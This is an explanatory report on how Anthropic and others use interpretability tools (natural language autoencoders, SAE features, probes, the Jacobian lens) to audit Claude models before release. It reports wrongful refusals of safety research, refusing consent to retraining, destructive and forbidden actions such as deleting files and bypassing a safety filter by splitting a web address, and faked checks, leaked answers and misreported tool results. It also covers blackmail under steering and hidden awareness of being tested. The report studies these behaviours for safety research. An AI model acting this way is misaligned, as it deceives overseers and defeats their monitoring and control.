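4. A learned linear transformation converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of h.

The last step is necessary because the reconstructor's own activation is its state after reading a prompt that contains a description, not the state the description is about, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out.

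Training tries to make the estimate, R(z), as close as possible to the original:

L = average of |h − R(z)|²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and the true activations as targets. The verbaliser affects the error only through the words it samples, so it is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the negative logarithm of the error as the reward and subtracted a penalty that grows as the verbaliser's word choices move away from its initial ones.

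They report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An NLA that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If outputting the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, its FVE would be 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. The one for Opus 4.6 scored lower throughout training than those for two smaller Claude models.

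### Why the descriptions need not be true

This objective doesn't reward a description for being true or readable, and it doesn't penalise a false statement unless the statement hurts the reconstruction. The verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code, or the verbaliser could copy out the text the model had just read.

The descriptions are readable mainly because of a training stage that comes before the reinforcement learning. In this stage, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote down what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these texts from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the texts, which already gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In early experiments without this stage, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. However, the descriptions sound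 like a model's thoughts partly because the training texts were another model's guesses at such thoughts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

The researchers tested whether the descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French, then running the reconstructor again. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. The verbaliser can't copy a full training context because the contexts were longer than the descriptions could be, but it does sometimes quote whole sentences.

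They also tested whether the descriptions contained facts that the activations should encode, such as a user's occupation. Scores on all five of these tasks rose during training, though one rose only from 83% to 86%. A language model that read the original text would probably have done well on all five, so the tasks measure progress in training and not an advantage over reading the transcript.

The verbaliser made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. Most of these claims were close to the text's subject. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several nearby tokens was more likely to be true. The researchers therefore looked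 for repeated themes in the descriptions. An auditor can check claims about the text against the transcript, but cannot check claims about the model's thoughts that way.

Researchers can still test a description by editing it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 usually completes the couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit. The researchers edited this description, changing the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break. When they made this addition strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering succeeded only about half the time. When they instead replaced the activation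 with the edited reconstruction, the rhyme did not change. The activation therefore contained a planned rhyme that affected the output, but the reconstruction captured it imperfectly.

### What the audit diagnosed

The best-supported finding concerns replies in the wrong language. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. One such message began with the user's mother sleeping in the next room and later mentioned vodka. The description of the activations at the word "next" already referred to Russian, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature for Russia activated there too. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced the vodka with champagne. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign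 languages.

This pattern led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They then found such examples, which strongly supports their explanation because the evidence comes from outside the model's activations. Retraining without the examples would test the cause more directly.

Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported the results of its tools. In one test, the model had to run code to compute a sum. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. SAE features related to deception were active, which raised the question of whether the model meant to deceive the user. The descriptions of its activations suggested instead that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and then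 reused that number.

An attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output, supported this explanation. A feature for numbers ending in 91, computed from the question, contributed more than a feature for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool's result. This is a fairly strong check because it estimates influence on the output, but it covers only one transcript.

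The descriptions referred to deception only after the model had written the false report. When Anthropic had the model write the user's next message, it produced questions such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. Three methods suggest that it noticed, but none of them measures intent.

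A third investigation examined refusals to help with AI safety research. Opus 4.6 refused 14% of a set of reasonable requests, compared with around 60% for earlier models. In one case, a user wanted to make test prompts more realistic in order to improve safety testing, and the model objected that this would undermine it. Anthropic worried that the model was hiding its real reason for refusing. The descriptions of its activations referred to a harmful request that should be refused, and SAE features for harmful and deceptive requests were active on the user's message, before the model began to answer. No new features for concealment became active where it gave its reasons. The model therefore seems to have sincerely misjudged the request. The absence of concealment features is the weakest evidence for this, because an SAE may have no feature for a given concept.

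Another finding has almost no independent support in the final model. An experiment published in December 2024 instructed Claude to serve a fictional company, Jones Foods, by playing down animal welfare. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes invented those instructions when it saw a prompt in the same format. The final version answered normally, but the descriptions of its activations still mentioned Jones Foods and December 2024. The early version's behaviour shows that the association once existed, but the verbaliser is a finetuned copy of an early Opus 4.6, so it might have supplied the association itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, as a general limitation, that the verbaliser can make inferences that the activation does not contain.

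After the audit, the researchers ran a more controlled experiment on unwritten reasoning about rewards. The user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions at one token of the system prompt and steered the model with the resulting difference vector. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector.

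This is better causal evidence than the rhyme experiment, because the edit did not insert the word the model was supposed to produce. But the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Recognising a test without writing so

In Anthropic's blackmail test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail, and its reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. A description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

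Since nobody can observe what the model believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether descriptions showing signs of evaluation awareness became more or less common when they should. They took transcripts from seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations, and described the activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. A grader model then checked the descriptions for signs of evaluation awareness, and a transcript counted as positive if at least one of its 50 descriptions did. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

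By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Written awareness exceeded 5% only in the blackmail test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, gives figures for some of the evaluations:

| Transcripts | Share with awareness in the descriptions |
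|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Real conversations on Claude.ai | Less than 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, the model never wrote that it suspected anything.

A transcript counts as aware if even one description is flagged, so the measure is sensitive to small error rates. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. The low rate on real conversations shows that errors were not that common there. On internal coding work, 2 of 50 transcripts were counted, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4% as the approximate noise level, but the sample is small and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%. The rates of 16% and 26% are therefore more convincing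 than rates just above 5%.

The researchers also added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, which raised measured awareness in all six evaluations they tried. Subtracting the direction lowered measured awareness. This confirms that the NLA responds to the direction, but not that the direction represents a belief. As a more natural check, they rewrote prompts to sound more realistic, for example by turning a formal chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same across 11 evaluations, though several drops were small enough to be noise.

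Some of what the grader counted may not have been suspicion of being tested. One description it accepted was only that the text was consistent with the format of a SWE-bench task. A model can recognise a familiar format without considering whether it is being tested.

The measure can also miss awareness that the model expresses in writing. In the blackmail test, it gave a lower rate than the model's own writing did. The written suspicion takes up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss it, but the suspicion was also absent from the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, and say that simpler tools such as linear probes might also detect unwritten awareness.

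To test whether this awareness affects conduct, Anthropic suppressed four directions in the model's activations related to being tested. Suppressing one of them led to moderately more misaligned behaviour in automated audits, mainly cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts. The rate rose above that of the unmodified Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. In the blackmail test and two similar ones, misbehaviour remained near zero. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse when it doesn't suspect a test. Alternatively, suspicion may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case that suspicion would protect real users as well.

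Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, received two early versions of Opus 4.6 in late January. It found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model wrote about being tested so often that Apollo declined to make a formal assessment.

### An audit with a known answer

To measure how much NLAs help an auditor, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the hidden-objective game. The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it did not know about the original study. It succeeded if its report established that the audited model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors in reward models, and failed if the report only listed the habits.

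The researchers trained the NLA and an SAE only on general text, without the planted documents that had taught the model about these errors. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In the earlier games, success had depended on the training data. A typical successful run began with a recipe that contained chocolate for no good reason. The agent applied the NLA to the response and found the habit described as a known reward-model bias.

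When the agent had access to the training data, the NLA's benefit depended on how much of it the agent could search. With all the data, an NLA still raised the success rate, while an SAE did not help. With only the pretraining text, which contained the planted documents, the agent did well using search alone and the NLA added nothing. The agent was less successful with all the data because it tended to look for the cause in the later stages of training and seldom searched the pretraining text. The NLA helped it explain the habits but did not significantly increase the number it found.

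The experiment favoured the NLA in several ways. The researchers placed it just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs from a later layer, at the depth used for Opus 4.6, revealed individual habits but not the reason for them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

The verbaliser also started as a copy of the model with the hidden objective, so it had already learned about the biases from the planted documents. Its training may have worked partly by getting that model to write outside the assistant's role, where its concealment was known to be weak. But the activations probably contributed too, because the relevant descriptions appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where earlier work had also found the bias feature.

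### Replications and criticism

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rebuilt the method on the open model Qwen3-8B. Mossing had worked on the original paper, so this is not a fully independent replication. They asked Qwen to guess a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. With almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The NLA therefore brought out information that the model encoded but could not report. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model may not need the descriptions for this purpose.

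They also found that an NLA can become less useful as its reconstruction improves. Every test score improved during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs got worse at identifying a book's period and at naming the method Qwen used to answer a maths problem without written reasoning. Their explanation is that facts useful to an auditor may help little in rebuilding the activation, so training replaces them with details that help more.

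False claims were easier to reduce. At the end of training, Bazzani and Mossing added 50 steps in which a judge model rewarded claims supported by the text and penalised claims contradicted by it. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, with little harm to most other scores. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The judge can check only claims about the text, so the improvement may not extend to claims about the model's thinking.

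*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) makes a sharper criticism, based on tests of one released NLA. The tests used the NLA's reconstructor to turn pairs of descriptions back into activations, then checked which reconstruction was closer to the true activation. The activation's own description gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. But when the alternative was a copy of that description with a single claim made false, the original was closer in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons (standard error 6.7 points), which is compatible with guessing.

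His test treats the original descriptions as true, but some of them probably contained errors, which would push the result towards 50%. Still, his result agrees with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, though the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true. Good reconstruction is therefore evidence that a description fits the activation overall, but not that any particular sentence in it is right.

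*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses secret-word models like those of Cywiński and colleagues to address the objection that descriptions only rewrite the input text. Models with different secrets can receive the same message, so the text alone cannot determine which word a description names.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied an NLA to the difference between such models' activations and those of the original model, and recovered the secret word for most of them. The researchers did not have to retrain the NLA for each lightly finetuned copy, which would reduce the work of auditing many versions. On emergent misalignment, the NLAs beat a black-box baseline but not the best existing methods for comparing models.

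NLAs may also be poor at predicting what a model would have done under other conditions. Bazzani and Mossing tried to tell from the descriptions whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor their improvements helped. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several activation-based methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a changed prompt would change the model's behaviour. An auditor who wants to know whether a model would misbehave outside a test still has to vary the conditions and observe what the model does. Anthropic has nevertheless kept using NLAs to generate hypotheses, including for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8.

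### The computing cost

The reinforcement learning for the open model Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 576 chip-hours, and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. A frontier model would need much more compute.

Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because each activation requires about 500 tokens of output. Describing 50 tokens of a transcript, as in the evaluation-awareness study, takes about 25,000 output tokens, and describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider 10,000 tokens the practical limit for describing a whole transcript, and many transcripts in real audits are longer. They also rule out running an NLA on every token during a model's reinforcement learning, though probes or SAEs might use little enough compute for that.

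Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of tokens needed by averaging neighbouring activations and describing the average. With groups of 16, describing the same transcript would take about 310,000 tokens. Averaging made secret words harder to recover, because the evidence for them is concentrated at the start of the assistant's turn. But it made it easier to detect when Qwen had invented a record or a result after a tool failed, because signs of the invention ran through the whole false passage. The descriptions revealed these inventions more often as the groups grew, until the groups became longer than the passage.

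## Interpretability in other pre-release audits

In 2025, Anthropic examined a model's activations before release for the first time, when it audited Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes this as the first white-box audit of a frontier model, as far as the company knows. Later audits used more tools on more transcripts. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic ran probes during most of post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. As with Opus 4.6, nobody had planted the faults Anthropic was looking for in these audits.

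### Signs of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Over the course of training, Sonnet 4.5 wrote increasingly often that it was being tested. Models rarely do anything harmful after writing this. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which also tested the model, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Discarding the transcripts that mention a test would still leave any in which the model suspected one without writing so, so Anthropic's researchers looked for these suspicions in the model's activations.

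They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a middle layer, ran an early post-training version and the final model on the same tests, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had grown. On tests of misbehaviour, four of the features that had grown most seemed related to recognising a test:

- fake or suspicious content, such as false statements and invented terms
- fictional content
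- machine-generated text
- the Rationalist movement and discussions of AI safety

On the honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, activation of the feature for fake content grew more than that of any other feature. The researchers measured only the honeypot prompts, so the feature was not responding to the model's own remarks about a test. Activations hardly changed on pretraining documents. However, the honeypots closely resembled scenarios used in training, so some of the growth may reflect the model's familiarity with that kind of text.

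Two other features became less active on tests of misbehaviour. One responds to mystical, often harmful AI characters, and the other to jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model's alignment had really improved. No features for deception or secrecy stood out among those that changed, but their absence is weak evidence, as it was with Opus 4.6.

The researchers also compared the models' scores for each possible next token, and exaggerated the differences:

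z(amplified) = z(new) + α · [z(new) − z(old)]

If a token scores 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one, it scores 3 at α = 1. Amplifying Sonnet 4.5's differences from Sonnet 4 made the model write about being in a test more frequently, and often earlier in its answer. In one case, the amplified model called the scenario a setup, while the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had not. The ordinary model's scores may therefore have reflected this suspicion even though its text did not mention it.

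### Suppressing the recognition

To test whether this recognition affected the model's behavior, the researchers chose 14 directions in its activations. Ten were SAE features, including the four above. Each of the other four was the difference between the activations for two prompts, such as one describing the assistant as undergoing testing and one describing it as having a conversation. The researchers then steered against one direction at a time, at every token, to make the model treat its situation as real.

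| Test | Sonnet 4.5 wrote of a test | Misaligned actions, normal | Misaligned actions, one direction suppressed | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The columns for normal and suppressed behaviour both refer to Sonnet 4.5. On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model write about tests less often. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features with equal force. This reduced the remarks about tests by less and produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model strongly does not by itself explain the misbehaviour. The control fits the ten SAE features among the 14 directions better than the four prompt differences,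 because the researchers had not adjusted those four to the same length.

The highest rate, 8% to 9%, probably overstates the typical effect. It is the largest of 14 results, and the researchers tuned the steering strength to get visible effects without making the text incoherent.

In one honeypot, the model could delete evidence of its own misconduct while logging was off. Normally it refused and did not mention a test. When Anthropic suppressed the direction for testing, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that the model had refused partly because it suspected a test, even though it didn't write this down. But the steered model wrote no reasoning about the deletion, which is unusual when Claude models misbehave in these scenarios, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have damaged its reasoning. The direction might also combine test recognition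 with something closer to ethics, although none of the prompt pairs mentioned good or bad conduct.

The researchers therefore also looked for a link in the unaltered model. They used 1,000 responses to the honeypots from an earlier version, because the final version gave too few responses that didn't mention a test. Among the responses that didn't mention one, the four features predicted misaligned behavior only slightly better than chance. Recognizing a test, whatever its overall effect, therefore explains little of why the model misbehaves in some runs and not others.

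In longer automated audits, suppression mostly made Sonnet 4.5 more likely to follow harmful instructions, but the model did not start pursuing hostile goals of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. Even in the worst case, the final model did no worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1, but the earlier version sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. Evaluation awareness therefore seems to account for some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's apparent improvement over those models.

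### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a new tool, the Jacobian lens. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. They argue that language models have something comparable, a small set of internal representations that a model can put into words and also uses for flexible reasoning. They developed the lens to find these representations.

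The logit lens treats every layer as if it encoded information in the same way as the last. The Jacobian lens first translates the earlier activation:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

p = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ, t)))

The derivative measures how a small change to the activation at layer ℓ and position t would change the last layer's activation at that position or a later one. Averaging over positions and 1,000 texts removes effects specific to one context and leaves the activation's general effect on what the model is likely to output. The second line applies the logit lens calculation to the translated activation.

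In the blackmail test, the lens was applied to Sonnet 4.5 as it read the prompt, before it had written anything. Early in the prompt, the top words included "fake" and "fictional". They included "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read about the executive's affair, and "survival" and "threat" when it read that the executive planned to shut it down.

The researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "simulation" and similar words from the activations, and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 altered runs, compared with 0 of 180 without the removal. If the removal had no effect and the runs were independent, the chance of all 13 attempts occurring in the altered runs would be less than 1 in 8,000. In most of the altered runs the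 model still refused on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend only on suspecting a test.

The lens also helped to interpret an omission by Opus 4.5. An automated auditor gave the model invented search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team, and the model left them out of its answer. Anthropic had treated such omissions as possible deception. At one position in the search results, the lens's top words included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took the results for an attack and ignored them.

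In one case from the Opus 4.6 audit, the model failed to find a bug in some code, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the point where the model's plan changed, and "fake" before the model had written any word related to deception.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on two models with planted faults. The first was the model from the hidden-objective game. At the start of its answers, the lens showed both "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words, even when the question was a multiplication. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective, and the logit lens found neither in the model that had it. The second model had learned reward hacking in coding tasks. When the researchers made its answers to ordinary coding requests begin with "I", the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick", which were almost absent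 from a clean model. The lens showed no sign of the fault on requests unrelated to coding.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew which words to count, and "reward" and "bias" appeared in a list that also contained "chat" and "assistant". The lens finds only concepts that fit into a single token, and the researchers warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass these representations altogether.

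### Claude Mythos Preview: what activations added to the record

For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic studied misbehaviour in training and in its own staff's use of Claude Code, its coding agent. The researchers used SAE features, steering and a verbaliser of the kind they had used on Opus 4.6. Four incidents show how these tools related to what the model had written:

| What the model did | What it wrote | What the activations added |
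|---|---|---|
| Injected code into a configuration file to gain permissions it lacked, then made the code erase itself | The method was "sneaky", and the erasure would keep later file comparisons clean | The verbaliser described a "cleanup to avoid detection"; features for concealment and manipulation were active |
| Came across the answer to its task, which it was not supposed to see, and submitted it | Its error range should look "tight but not implausibly tight" | No worrying features during the search that exposed the answer; features for cheating afterwards |
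| Used macros despite a ban, and set a variable named No_macro_used to "True" | Nothing about grading | The verbaliser described a trick to mislead automated checks |
| Deleted a test file when told not to modify any | Removing a file is different from modifying one | The verbaliser described worry about a penalty; a feature for knowing rule-breaking was active |

An attentive reader could have caught most of this without the activations. The model's written reasoning is incriminating in the second incident, and the false variable is visible in the code in the third. The activations mainly added evidence about intent. For example, they suggest that the model first saw the answer by accident and that its explanation for the self-erasing code was incomplete.

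The researchers mainly checked whether the SAE features agreed with the verbaliser's descriptions. As with Opus 4.6, they also gave more weight to descriptions that recurred at several tokens. For the deleted test, descriptions at about 10% of tokens referred to grading, but no SAE feature did. Anthropic still trusts the descriptions and suspects that its SAE was too small to learn such a feature. According to the prompt for this task, most of the reward came from making failing tests pass, so the descriptions might partly reflect the prompt. The researchers did not test whether thoughts about a grader affected the model's behaviour in either of the last two incidents.

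The tools could also give different impressions of the same action. After a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting, the model planned to leave a place for the user to add it later. SAE features for secrecy and policy violation were active, but the descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the model represented the act as bypassing a check but not as wrong.

Steering produced the more surprising results. In one transcript, a feature for unsafe code was active while the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials that it did not have. Strengthening this feature made the search less common, because the model began to refuse the task as unsafe. Weakening it also made the search less common, because the model did not consider searching memory and worked by ordinary means. An active "unsafe" feature therefore doesn't show whether it is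 pushing the model toward unsafe behavior or away from it.

The best-supported account concerns destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The researchers cut off real transcripts just before the destructive step and let the model continue under steering. Steering with directions for calm, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often, while directions for frustration or a careful personality had the opposite effect. In unsteered transcripts, the positive directions were also more active before destructive steps than before harmless ones. Both kinds of evidence link these directions to destructive actions, but they don't show that the model feels anything.

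The researchers had less success explaining how training had changed such behaviour. A single feature's effect often differed between versions of the model, and they found no clear link between that effect and how much the feature's activity had changed. A simple text search of the training data sometimes worked better, because it turned up examples that directly rewarded the behaviour.

All these analyses used early versions of Mythos Preview. Anthropic has not seen the cover-ups in the final one.

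The researchers measured evaluation awareness by applying the verbaliser at the start of each of the model's turns in automated audits, excluding scenarios that mentioned testing. They found awareness in 7.6% of turns, mostly without the model mentioning it in writing, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In ordinary coding work, they found awareness in 7 of about 2,700 turns. This suggests that the method rarely gives false positives, though Anthropic notes that these may be more common in high-stakes conversations. A separate probe's results agreed only weakly with the verbaliser's.

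As before, suppressing awareness made the model somewhat more willing to help with misuse. Its overall rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below the rates for the unaltered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

### Claude Mythos 5: monitoring most of post-training

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards. According to their *System Card* (2026), Anthropic ran probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and evaluation awareness on every transcript during most of post-training. Claude-based software grouped and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts. An investigator agent used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to look for places where the activations did not match the stated reasoning, and people reviewed the most worrying cases. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems found this way, but never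 trained the model on the probe scores.

In one automated audit, the rules forbade direct internet access and a filter rejected a web address. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, then split the address into fragments the filter would not recognise. The NLA output described this as a trick to bypass the filter. In another audit, the model described an image that was missing from the conversation, and the NLA output repeatedly described the model as fabricating.

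A probe for boredom revealed a third case almost by accident. It flagged a transcript in which a coding agent had found the finished solution to its task in the project's history, used it, and not mentioned this in its report.

Some NLA descriptions are hard to interpret. When an auditor asked the model to consent to retraining, it declined but said it would not resist. The NLA's descriptions of the same tokens included "weighing sabotage". The conversation was about the model's autonomy and its objections to retraining, so the idea of sabotage may have come from the NLA rather than the model. Anthropic warns that such descriptions show only what the model associates with its situation, and reports no serious resistance or sabotage in the model's behaviour.

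The most systematic part of the audit concerned grader awareness, meaning signs that the model expects a grader to score its work. The researchers used the NLA to describe 50 random tokens from each coding transcript, and separated awareness of a grader from attempts to exploit one. Both were more common in training tasks where the model could raise its reward by impressing a grading model, and attempts at exploitation occurred almost only in those tasks. Awareness in these tasks also increased during training. A monitor that read the chain of thought detected an increase too, but flagged far fewer transcripts than the NLA. Probes built from pairs of prompts broadly supported the NLA's results, while SAEs could not measure grader awareness.

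Steering against grader awareness made the model less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its good conduct, or declare that it had followed instructions. Its reward also fell, which fits the idea that it had learned these habits to please graders. Its coding solutions stayed largely the same. The researchers also rewrote training prompts to look more like real use. The habits again became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else in the prompts must also encourage these habits.

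This work used a version of the model that differs in important ways from the released one. It also doesn't resolve the larger worry that training a model to please graders might teach it to exploit the literal wording of tasks more generally. Anthropic says it has no direct evidence for or against this. Researchers could test it directly by steering the model towards grader awareness and checking whether it cheats more.

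### How much the risk judgements depended on this work

Anthropic has used white-box evidence alongside other evidence to support its risk judgements. For Sonnet 4.5, the white-box evidence answered the objection that the model's good test results might come only from evaluation awareness. The model still compared well with earlier ones when researchers suppressed that awareness. But Anthropic said that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests would not be enough, and that it also needed to see the model act in fully realistic situations.

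For Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the overall risk from misalignment to be very low. Three methods had found high rates of evaluation awareness in the automated audits: probes, the NLA and follow-up questions to the model. They agreed with one another only weakly. Anthropic gives four reasons why it is still fairly confident that its tests would reveal major problems:

- It has realistic data from its own use of Claude for some of the most worrying scenarios.
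- Earlier Claude models behaved in use much as the tests had predicted.
- When researchers interfered with the model's reasoning about tests, its behaviour generally changed little.
- A real high-stakes situation might seem so strange that the model would suspect a test there too.

Only the third reason comes from white-box work, and Anthropic calls the fourth speculative. The second reason depends on Mythos 5 resembling its predecessors. For Opus 4.8, released shortly before, Anthropic judged catastrophic risk to be low "given our current mitigations", so that conclusion rested on safeguards as well as the model's character.

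Suppression is also weaker evidence when it hardly changes a model's behaviour, because the model may be well aligned or the researchers may have missed the representations that matter. The choice of direction made a large difference in Sonnet 4.5, where suppressing some directions left misaligned actions on the honeypots at zero.

### Why these audits have no detection rate

The detection rates of these audits are unknown, because nobody knows how many faults the models had. The published cases from the Mythos 5 audit could look the same whether the audit found every serious fault or one in ten.

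Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals they cannot see, and they estimate the total from the overlap between two searches. Suppose that one auditing tool found 20 faults, a second found 15, and 10 were in both sets. The first tool would have found 10 of the second tool's 15, or two thirds. If that share held for all faults, there would be about 30, of which the two tools together had found 25:

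estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

This works only if the two searches are independent. Auditing tools tend to catch the same obvious faults, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. In the Mythos 5 audit, the auditors mostly ran the NLA on transcripts that the probes or other methods had already flagged, so it had little chance of finding faults that those methods had missed.

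A false positive rate is difficult to establish for a related reason. Reviewers can often confirm that a model deleted a file or broke a rule, but it is much harder to confirm whether it meant to deceive anyone, and auditors need the activations most when judging intent. In the Mythos Preview audit, the monitoring software flagged a transcript when a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% for a reference set. If training transcripts resembled that set, each feature would flag about 1,000 of every 100,000, even if the model had done nothing wrong in any of them. Filters then removed uninteresting cases, such as fiction and text that only discussed deception, and people read the most worrying groups of the remaining transcripts.

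## Reward hacking in agents: detection from activations

Reward hacking arises in ordinary training, and researchers can often check a suspected case against what the task required. They can therefore measure a detector's errors more easily than for most naturally occurring misbehaviour. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training AI agents, describes typical cases. In a test on Django, a web framework, a model looked up the official bug fix in the project's version history and used it. In another task, it copied the function it was supposed to write from a leftover build folder. The developers had not planted either shortcut, and they later removed such files. Copied code may pass every test, but researchers can trace its source in the record of the model's commands without having to establish whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

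### Goodfire's probes

*Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, summarises a paper by Bergen and colleagues there. They ran three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. Their broad definition includes copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently, which is much milder than tampering with a grader. Rates vary widely between models. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% probability of cheating and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

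Bergen and colleagues looked for an internal signal of reward hacking by computing the difference between a model's average activations on correct and hacky examples of simple synthetic code. Goodfire reports that probes for reward hacking work in real time, generalise well beyond their training data and catch hacks that chain-of-thought monitors miss.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. It rents its interpretability tools to other AI companies, and a February 2026 funding round valued it at $1.25 billion, as Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Independent measurements of similar detectors are therefore especially useful.

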